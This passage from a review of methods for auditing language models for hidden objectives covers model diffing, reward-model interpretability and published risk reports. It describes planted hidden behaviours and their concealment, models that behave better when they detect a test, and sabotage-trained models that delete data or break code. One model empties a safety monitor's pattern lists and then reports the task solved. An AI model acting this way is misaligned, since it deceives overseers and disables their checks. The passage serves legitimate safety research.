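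This is a good start for an audit, but the tokens reveal topics more than preferences. "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, ranked fifth because reward models supposedly penalise one feature of Kotlin code. The token doesn't show whether the model tends to include or omit that feature. An auditor would still have to ask for Kotlin code and compare the two models' probabilities for versions with and without the feature.

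The comparison also covers every stage of training, because the log-ratio between the final model and the original Llama is the sum of the log-ratios for each stage. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues first trained Llama on the fake documents and then used direct preference optimisation to reward the exploitation of errors. Only the later stages rewarded behaviour, so a high value for "chocolate" may mean that the model favours chocolate or merely that it was trained on a lot of text about chocolate. A developer who had saved the model between stages could calculate the log-ratio for each one, but an outsider with only the first and last versions could not.

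The results also depend on the choice of text. Spanish or multilingual text brought up colour words, which relate to an invented preference for using them in Spanish answers. School mathematics problems brought up an error about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would need to try many kinds of text. The method also needs the logits of both models, and it currently works only if both models divide text into the same tokens.

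Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining, which looks for differences in the two models' outputs, with a method that looks for differences in their internal activations. They used models fine-tuned on a narrow subject, with up to twice as much ordinary text mixed in to hide it. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every mixture, and an AI agent that received its tokens described the subject more accurately.

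### Amplifying the difference

Auditors can also use the log-ratio to change what a model writes. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls its version adversarial decoding. The simplest way to amplify the difference is to sample from the logits

q_new(s, y) + α · Δ(s, y),

where α sets the strength. In the museum example, "chocolate" has a probability of about 0.09 with α = 1 and 0.67 with α = 2. In effect, the auditor increases the implied reward until its influence becomes visible. Kocher and colleagues point out a drawback of such methods: the strength needed to bring out a very unlikely token may also make the text incoherent.

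The conference paper tested adversarial decoding on *AuditBench*, along with a second method that works on the weights. Fine-tuning changes each weight matrix W by some amount ΔW, and singular value decomposition splits this change into simple components, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The second method adds only the first component to the original model and questions the resulting model. In the *AuditBench* models, most of the change to a weight matrix lies in one or two components. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* suggests that the largest may contain the hidden behaviour and the smaller ones the training to conceal it, in which case removing the smaller ones should leave a model that discloses the behaviour. The post describes this explanation as unverified.

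Reported success rates were 85 to 98 per cent on models trained on documents, but only 18 to 38 per cent on those trained on conversations. Adversarial decoding performed about as well overall. It also worked without the original model, using a model given a prompt about safety as the reference. This is useful for outside auditors, but the difference between the two models then depends partly on the auditor's prompt, so it is no longer the implied reward of fine-tuning.

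The weight method did much worse on the model that pleases reward models, whose training spread the change over more components. When the method kept one component, the investigating agent found none of the 52 errors. With three components, it found three errors, though it was allowed only ten guesses, and it began to mention reward models. Keeping one component seems to suit models with one planted behaviour, but an auditor would not know in advance how many planted behaviours a model has.

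In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), an improved method based on a language model performed about as well as a more complex one based on sparse autoencoders, and it usually described the differences between models in more abstract terms. An abstract description such as "flatters people in authority" is often more useful to an auditor than a list of words.

### Distinguishing saboteurs from harmless models

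*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models, which *AuditBench* lacks. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two versions without that training. The sabotage-trained models deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers, mostly when the work was for Anthropic. The researchers did not train them to evade an audit.

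An automated agent first tested the models in about 2,100 conversations. A human auditor then had two hours with the results and classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each harmless model. In one conversation, a user asked a saboteur to fix a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious patterns, so the monitor could no longer detect anything, and reported that it had solved the problem.

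The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The agent had usually flagged the damaging conversations correctly, but averaging their scores with thousands of others hid this evidence. The harmless versions also behaved worse than the Claude models that Anthropic sells, which made the averages harder to tell apart. The human auditor succeeded by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

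The audit worked on models that sometimes sabotaged openly and had not been trained to hide it. Treutlein and colleagues expect auditing to be much harder when a model's sabotage looks like honest mistakes, or when the model behaves well whenever it detects a test.

### Testing a suspicion by further training

An auditor who already suspects a certain behaviour can test for it by trying to teach it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of the behaviour while letting only a small, random fraction of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it everywhere more easily than a model that doesn't. They measure

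R = behaviour score with a fraction of the weights / behaviour score with all of them.

In a first test, researchers planted five behaviours, such as leaving out obvious risks, that appeared only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the answer. Ten standard attacks, including forcing the opening words of the answer, could not distinguish these models from harmless copies. After further training in which only 5 per cent of the weights could change, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its copy in all five cases. There was no such difference when too few weights could change, because neither model learned anything, or when too many could, because both learned the behaviour.

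The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the original model, although the examples were only related to the planted behaviours. For the model biased against AI regulation, for instance, the examples dismissed a company's internal safety checks. But the researchers had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly, so the other *AuditBench* models may be harder to distinguish.

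They then tested the method on behaviour that nobody had planted. Earlier researchers had found prompts that make the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B pretend to have run code, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the weights, R was 0.64 for pretending to run code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. This is encouraging evidence that the method works beyond planted behaviours, but it comes from only a few cases.

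Limited-parameter fine-tuning can only confirm behaviours an auditor already suspects, because the auditor has to supply the examples. It also doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often it raises false alarms or misses a real behaviour, and an auditor would need both rates to interpret a result for a new model.

### What planted objectives leave open

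Planting an objective gives researchers a known answer, but it also leaves traces that an unplanned objective may lack. The fake documents explicitly stated the objective of Marks and colleagues' model. This probably made the model more likely to disclose the objective and helped the sparse autoencoders learn features for it. It also gave three teams something to find in the data. An objective learned from millions of ordinary examples might not be stated in any document, in which case a search for "reward model" would not reveal it.

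Researchers usually plant an objective in a short, narrow stage at the end of training, so the change is concentrated and an earlier version of the model without the objective exists. Methods that compare two models rely on both facts. To find a preference that developed during the original training, auditors would have to compare the model with a much earlier version, and the log-ratio would include everything else the model had learned in between.

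The way researchers plant and conceal a behaviour also affects how often audits succeed. The average success rate across tools in *AuditBench* was 51.3 per cent for the easiest kind of model and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, with the same 14 behaviours in both. Nobody knows which kind is closer to a model with an unplanned objective. Such a model might be easier to audit, since nobody would have trained it to hide its objective, or harder, if it had learned to hide it in ways researchers had not anticipated.

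The planted objective may be an incomplete description of what a model learned. The *AuditBench* models inherited some odd behaviours from Llama, and an agent that reports one of these gets no credit for it. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that found real differences between a model with a planted secret and its base, but not the intended one. The post attributes this to the planted model rather than the agents. If that is right, the agents described the effects of training more accurately than the researchers' label did, but a benchmark would have counted their answers as failures.

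These experiments also don't show whether language models are easier or harder to inspect than other designs. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a similar game with convolutional networks, a common design for classifying images, in which one team must identify which of two networks contains a hidden harmful behaviour. No counterpart of *AuditBench* for energy-based models is widely known. None of the energy-based or diffusion studies described earlier planted a preference and asked people who didn't know it to find it. A fair comparison would plant the same dislike of lawns in an energy-based planner and in a language model that writes plans, and give auditors equal time with each. It would also need a version in which auditors have no clean earlier model, because with one they could find the dislike in either design by subtracting one model's scores from the other's.

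## Reward models as explicit scores

Many developers of language models already use reward models, which are networks that score a complete output with one number. The score is learned, and anyone with the weights can compute it for any response, so reward models are a natural test of whether an explicit score makes a learned objective easier to inspect.

Developers need reward models because most language tasks have no written rule for success. A program can determine who won a game of Go, but nobody can write one that measures helpfulness. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat learning a reward from people's comparisons as related to inverse reinforcement learning.

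Developers usually start from a trained language model and replace the layer that scores every possible next token with one that outputs a single number. They then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which people preferred y⁺ to y⁻, and minimise

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

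The negative of the reward is an energy. If E = −r, the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ becomes

exp(−E₁) / (exp(−E₁) + exp(−E₂)).

This is an energy-based model with only two configurations, as *Aligning Transformers with Continuous Feedback via Energy Rank Alignment* (2024) describes it. The partition function has two terms, so training never has to sum over all possible responses. As in direct preference optimisation, only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt matter.

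### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family. Nine ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public benchmark. The researchers used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for the Llama models and 256,000 for the Gemma models, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

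The table shows two models from the same developer.

| Base model | Among the highest scores | Among the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | "love", "felicity", "wonder", "hope" | "Hitler", "murderers", words for rape, slurs |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | "freedom", "love", "life", "imagination" | ".assertFalse" and other code, "homosexuals", "jihadists" |

Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect these words appear mostly in the rejected responses in the training data, but developers document that data too poorly for anyone to be sure.

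The researchers also had the models rank about 7,500 things, people and ideas from EloEverything, a website where volunteers had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of them. On average, two reward models put roughly 78 per cent of pairs in the same order, while a reward model and the volunteers did so for about 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. "Black people" came about 200th in the volunteers' ranking and about 6,600th, on average, in the models'. The volunteers are not a representative sample, so a model that differs from them is not necessarily wrong. But the differences between models mean that developers cannot swap one high-ranking reward model for another and expect the same preferences.

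Many tokens scored badly as answers to both "best thing ever" and "worst thing ever", and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both, so the models were not simply reversing a single scale from good to bad. When the prompt asked for the best thing, the scores distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones in nine of the ten models. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, though clearly in only five models. An auditor who asks only about good answers may therefore learn little about how a reward model distinguishes among bad ones.

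Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. The link was significant in all ten models for the "best" prompt, eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain some of this. When the researchers controlled for sentiment, the link was significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The evidence for a bias towards common words is good for "worst" and weak for "best". Christian and colleagues think the bias may be left over from the underlying language model, which learned to predict common words.

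### What sampling would miss, and what single words leave out

Sampling answers from a chatbot shows only the likely ones. The chatbot would almost never call ".assertFalse" or "homosexuals" the greatest thing ever, so no practical number of samples would show how it ranks those two answers.

A language model gives probabilities for its whole vocabulary in a single pass, whereas a reward model has to score each answer separately. But these probabilities also depend on how sentences usually begin. When Christian and colleagues ranked tokens by the log-probabilities of Gemma models, "The" and "A" came near the top of many lists. Subtracting a token's log-probability as the worst thing from its log-probability as the best thing removed some of these common openings. In the newer and larger models, the resulting ranking began to resemble that of the reward models, which ranged from love to despair.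 The reward models' explicit scores gave a cleaner ranking, but an auditor could get part of it from an ordinary language model.

One-word answers leave out most of what developers use reward models to judge, such as whether an explanation is correct or a refusal justified. An auditor also cannot predict the score of a phrase from the scores of its tokens. The researchers searched for high-scoring short strings by repeatedly swapping tokens. In the smaller Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scored 4.6 alone and 9.0 with two asterisks on each side, the usual code for bold type. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap this large predicts that people would choose the version with asterisks 99 per cent of the time. The researchers did not extend their tests of framing and of agreement with people to longer strings.

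### Preferences inherited from the base model

One reward model ranked "love" first and another ranked "freedom" first, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated this difference by extending the test to 54 prompts. For positive prompts, Llama-based reward models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "friends".

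The researchers then trained their own reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. It seemed to take 100,000 comparisons or more to overcome the difference. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after 100,000.

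They traced the difference to the original language models by treating the log-ratio between Llama and Gemma as an implied reward. The plain log-ratio gave extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. Of some 85,500 shared tokens, "Freedom" came first and "Love" second from last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models that they compared. The reward models' scores were enough to reveal the difference in values, but to find its source the researchers needed new training runs and access to the earlier models.

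### A score built from labelled features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, designed a reward model, SARM, whose last step people can read. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations halfway through a Llama 3 model, taken at the last token of each sentence. They discarded the later layers, froze the part of the autoencoder that computes features, and trained the remaining layers on about 80,000 comparisons, together with one weight wᵢ for each feature. The score is

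r = Σ wᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i. In the largest version, at most 192 of about 65,000 features are active at once, so every score is a sum of no more than 192 terms. GPT-4o then labelled features by reading texts that activated them. A feature it described as harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, for example, and one for ethical considerations has a positive weight.

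This form did not make the reward model less accurate than comparable ones on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

| Reward model | Parameters | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| SARM, largest version | 4.3 billion | 73.6 |
| The same, with an untrained layer in place of the autoencoder's | 4.3 billion | 68.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 (ordinary) | 7.5 billion | 71.8 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (ordinary) | 27 billion | 72.5 |

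The comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary reward model that led the benchmark's public ranking according to *One Bias After Another* (2026).

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could steer the score. They multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe responses by a constant. Scores for good responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while scores for bad responses to those prompts and for all responses on other subjects hardly moved. Changing a feature's weight can affect only responses in which that feature is active, so the experiment shows that this feature is active mainly in good responses to safety prompts. It doesn't test GPT-4o's labels for the other features.

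Some of those labels look doubtful. The texts that activated the "ethical considerations" feature include a stock closing line inviting further questions, and those for a "derogatory and offensive" feature include advice to live frugally and move house often. GPT-4o rated how consistent each feature's examples were, but the researchers did not check whether a label predicts when the feature is active in new text. They acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match human concepts.

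Related projects have similar gaps. *SparseRM* (2025) looks up existing labels for the ten features most prominent on a truthfulness test, and four concern judging whether a statement is correct. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) interprets two features, calls one of the labels only suggestive, and does not claim that either feature causes the model's reasoning.

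### Whether an explanation of a score is right

An ordinary reward model's score is also a weighted sum, but the activations it adds up have no labels. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses this sum to divide a score exactly among the network's components. This is simpler than in a language model, because a reward model has one output instead of tens of thousands. In the two reward models Nadaf examined, the last few layers usually contributed the most.

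Nadaf then tested which components the score depended on by replacing each one's activations with those from the rejected response. The two methods ranked the components differently, with average rank correlations of −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. In one example, a component in the last layer contributed 5.6 points to the gap between two responses, yet replacing it changed almost nothing. Replacing a component in the first layer changed the score by 30 points. Later layers all depend on the early ones, whereas other routes through the network can compensate when a late component is replaced. Nadaf ran this test on only three pairs of responses per model, so the exact correlations mean little.

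SARM has the same limitation. Its weighted sum shows exactly which features produced a score, but not why those features were active, because half a transformer computes their activations.

An explicit score makes an explanation easy to test. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model suggest behaviours that might explain why one response outscored another. They then had each behaviour added to the lower-scoring response and removed from the higher-scoring one, and checked whether the reward model's scores rose and fell as predicted. GPT-4o's suggestions passed both checks 35 to 38 per cent of the time, depending on the reward model. A smaller model trained on the results of earlier checks reached 48 per cent at best. Most of these plausible explanations therefore failed at least one check, although some failures may have come from rewrites that also changed something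 else.

A reward model makes it easy to score and compare responses, but explaining a score takes the same experiments and interpretability tools as explaining any other transformer's output.

### From the score to the trained policy

Someone who fully understood a reward model still could not be sure what a language model trained on it would do. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), so it also depends on the reference model and on β. Suppose a reward model scores all ordinary responses equally but gives 10 points more to one strange response, which the reference model writes once in 10,000 responses. With β = 1, the optimal policy writes the strange response 69 per cent of the time, and with β = 2 it does so only 1.5 per cent of the time. An auditor who scored 1,000 responses from the reference model would have about a one in ten chance of seeing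 it.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in a real training run. Reward models often favour long answers, so the researchers subtracted a length penalty from the reward while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model gave shorter answers, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and made more errors on open-ended factual questions. Neither side effect appeared when they trained without the penalty. Correcting one bias had apparently caused training to reinforce another.

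They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of audit responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or makes the policy worse. This holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in the set, because the trained policy may write responses unlike any of them. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out these failures. They recommend optimising a policy against the corrected reward and measuring several traits of its responses, such as length, confidence and flattery.

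*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a systematic shift in human raters' state could bias a reward model and, in turn, change a policy's behaviour, but notes that the size of this effect in deployed systems has not yet been measured.

A policy can also learn an objective that the reward model does not contain. Marks and colleagues invented a set of reward model biases, including one that favors chocolate, and their language model had the objective of getting high scores from reward models. An auditor who queried a reward model with these biases could find the high scores for chocolate, but not the language model's objective.

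## Language models with no planted objective

Nobody knows in advance what objectives a deployed language model has learned. Researchers have tried to infer them from the model's outputs and choices, and have looked for them among its internal components.

### Inferring a reward from outputs

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to use inverse reinforcement learning on language models. The researchers fine-tuned two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' output. Because they had chosen the training objective themselves, this was another test against a known answer.

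The recovered reward is a weighted sum,

R(y) = w·h(y) + b,

where h(y) is the list of numbers with which the original model internally represents the text y. To fit the weights, the researchers paired a harmless output from the fine-tuned model with a toxic output from the earlier one. The loss falls as the harmless text outscores the toxic one by more, and it penalises pairs in the wrong order especially heavily.

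The recovered rewards classified unseen sentences as toxic or harmless with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues also used the rewards to fine-tune new models. The table shows how often each model's output was toxic on a public set of prompts.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Original reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
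| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The original fine-tuning hardly changed the larger model, so there was little learned behaviour to recover, yet the reward recovered from it was more accurate than the smaller model's. Much of that accuracy probably came from sorting the examples into toxic and harmless before fitting anything, which specified the trait to recover. The fine-tuned model still mattered somewhat, because accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when its fine-tuning had gone badly.

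The recovered reward was also ambiguous. The researchers saved a version after each of 60 rounds of fitting and compared eight that classified about equally well. Some gave toxic sentences large penalties, while others mainly gave harmless sentences large rewards. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength, because developers can choose the version that suits their needs. But an auditor who wants to know what a particular model prefers needs the correct version, and can't tell from the data which of the eight that is.

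*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, estimates a probability distribution over rewards rather than a single reward. It can then flag prompts on which the inferred reward is too uncertain to trust. Methods that infer rewards from recorded behaviour still can't cover choices missing from the record, as Sun and van der Schaar explain. With a language model, auditors can prompt it to make those choices.

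### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote about 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from sums of money to world events, and repeatedly asked language models which of two they preferred. They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices by assigning a number to each outcome. Nobody had trained these models to have particular utilities for the study.

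Their statistical model treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the denominator is 1 for every pair, and a model chooses A over B and B over C 84 per cent of the time each. Both gaps in utility are then 1, so the fit predicts that the model will choose A over C 98 per cent of the time. If the model usually chooses C over A, its preferences run in a circle and no set of utilities can explain them.

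Larger models fitted this description better. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but the largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fit. Since 500 outcomes form about 125,000 pairs, a list of 500 means and variances compresses the model's answers. This makes the list more informative than the implied reward that exists for any language model by definition.

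The researchers also found signs of the utilities inside the models. In larger models, a linear function of the activations could predict an outcome's utility from its description. This does not establish that the models use those activations to choose, because the function might respond to how pleasant a description sounds, which would be correlated with the choices.

The most widely discussed finding was that GPT-4o appeared to value lives in different countries very unequally, at a rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. To calculate such rates, the researchers fitted the utility of saving N people in a country with a curve of the form

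U(N) = a·log N + b.

If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a), so a small gap in b can produce a large ratio even when the model's answers show only a slight preference. With a = 0.1 and a gap of 0.23, the rate is ten to one, but the model would choose the favoured country only 59 per cent of the time when the numbers of lives are equal and the denominator in the choice formula is 1.

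The format of the question may also create preferences. A model that regards two groups of lives as equally valuable still has to pick one, and any slight association with either country then counts as a preference. The prompt also described the options as observations about the world and asked which implied state the model preferred, so a model could respond to what an observation suggests about the rest of the world rather than to the lives saved. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested survey questions about cultural values and found that models' answers changed a great deal with the presentation format.

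Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated some of these problems. They asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, so that a model which always picks the first option counts as indifferent. They also varied the language, wording and option labels, and found that the fitted utilities remained similar. These checks make it unlikely that the utilities are just noise. But in all of them the model still chooses between two written descriptions, and a preference that is stable in that task may not determine what the model does elsewhere. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, the largest models gave the outcome with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. The fitted utilities therefore have some predictive power outside the original format, but they miss a large share of the choices.

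### Whether neurons are readable

Another approach is to look for the objective among the network's parts. Neurons, the individual units in a transformer's processing layers, are the obvious place to start. For several years, most researchers thought neurons were unsuitable because many respond to apparently unrelated things. Anthropic (2023), for example, described a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders instead.

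In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and traced causal circuits directly through the neurons. In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a pole, and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

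Cammarata thinks that a neuron's apparently unrelated responses often share a history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90 per cent figure depends on what one counts as a single job and how weak an activation one includes.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that routes each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron studied. Using only that description, another model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage.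 The test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. A description such as "mentions Colorado" would pass even if the neuron also fired for Utah.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute rather than what makes them fire. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the model's running representation of the text. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, though most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

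A model can be hard to understand even when most of its neurons can be understood individually. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If Cammarata's 90 per cent held for the 286,000 neurons needed on a single token, nearly 29,000 of them would still have a second role or one that nobody understands.

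The texts used to test the descriptions also matter for an audit. Responding to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability researchers originally hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes. An auditor could miss this role if the texts used to describe the neuron rarely mentioned tornadoes, and an unwanted behaviour might depend on something even rarer.

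None of these studies looked for an objective. A neuron that promotes "John" shows how the model completes a sentence, and a neuron for deception, like the blood feature in an image model, would show only what the model can represent. The neurons do have practical uses. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons usually detect harmful text better than keyword search but less well than trained classifiers. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, but this involved comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the model before fine-tuning.

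Readable neurons would also not be a reason to prefer one design over another. An Energy-Based Transformer has layers similar to those of an ordinary transformer, so if researchers can read an ordinary transformer's neurons, they may be able to read an Energy-Based Transformer's too, though nobody appears to have tried.

### Planning ahead

A stronger sign of an objective would be an internal representation of a future result that guides the steps towards it. The best-known example in a language model is from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote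 a different line ending in "habit", and when they activated a "green" feature, it wrote one that led up to "green".

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found something similar in a chess-playing transformer, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a simple probe could predict the network's best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Altering the activations on the square of that future move impaired the network's choice of current move much more than altering those on most other squares.

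Both results are causal, so the networks do use information about the future. But some look-ahead is expected from any accurate next-token predictor, because the conversion requires each token's logit to include the value of its continuations. Even to choose between "a" and "an", a model has to anticipate the next word. A model can therefore plan in this sense without having any objective beyond accurate prediction.

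The planned word "rabbit" counts as a represented goal for one line of verse. Sen Sharma and colleagues similarly read the next programming task from attention heads. Both came from the prompt and would lose their relevance once the line or task was finished. A learned objective would have to persist across prompts and help determine which plans the model makes. For the poem, this might be a general preference for rhyme or for pleasing the user. Lindsey and colleagues found the candidate words, but not a number by which the model ranked finished poems. The chess study likewise located a future move, but not the criterion that led the model to prefer it. There is now some evidence of the search that Hubinger and colleagues describe, but little evidence of the explicitly represented criterion.

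### What audits of deployed models can conclude

Developers have to decide whether to release models before these questions are settled. Anthropic has published several reports on the risk that its models might act against people's intentions, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed them. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) were "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. They did not consider this enough reassurance, so they also relied on the model's limited ability to carry out complex sabotage undetected. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that the model could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not make obvious.

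In its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) questioned how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and METR knew of some minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

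Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and other models. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, and calls unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the details of how Anthropic trained these models, and the alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons, but less convincing if one problem, such as models behaving well whenever they detect a test, could undermine several at once. Anthropic lists undetected test awareness among the report's limitations, along with context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find than expected.

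In October, METR responded with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the models' training to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

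Their doubt about detection limits what a clean result can prove. Suppose auditors initially see a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous objective, and suppose harmless models always pass the audit.

| Chance that the audit finds a real objective | Suspicion after the model passes |
|---|---|
| 22% | 8.0% |
| 51% | 5.2% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

The first two rows use the average success rates for the hardest and easiest models in *AuditBench*, where the agent knew there was something to find. At the lower rate, passing the audit hardly changes the suspicion. Nobody knows the rate for a deployed model. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

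An explicit energy would not remove this difficulty. If a network's preferences change when the input looks like a test, the energies it computes will change too, so an auditor who scores plans only in artificial settings will get energies that may not match those in real use.

### If there is no compact objective to find

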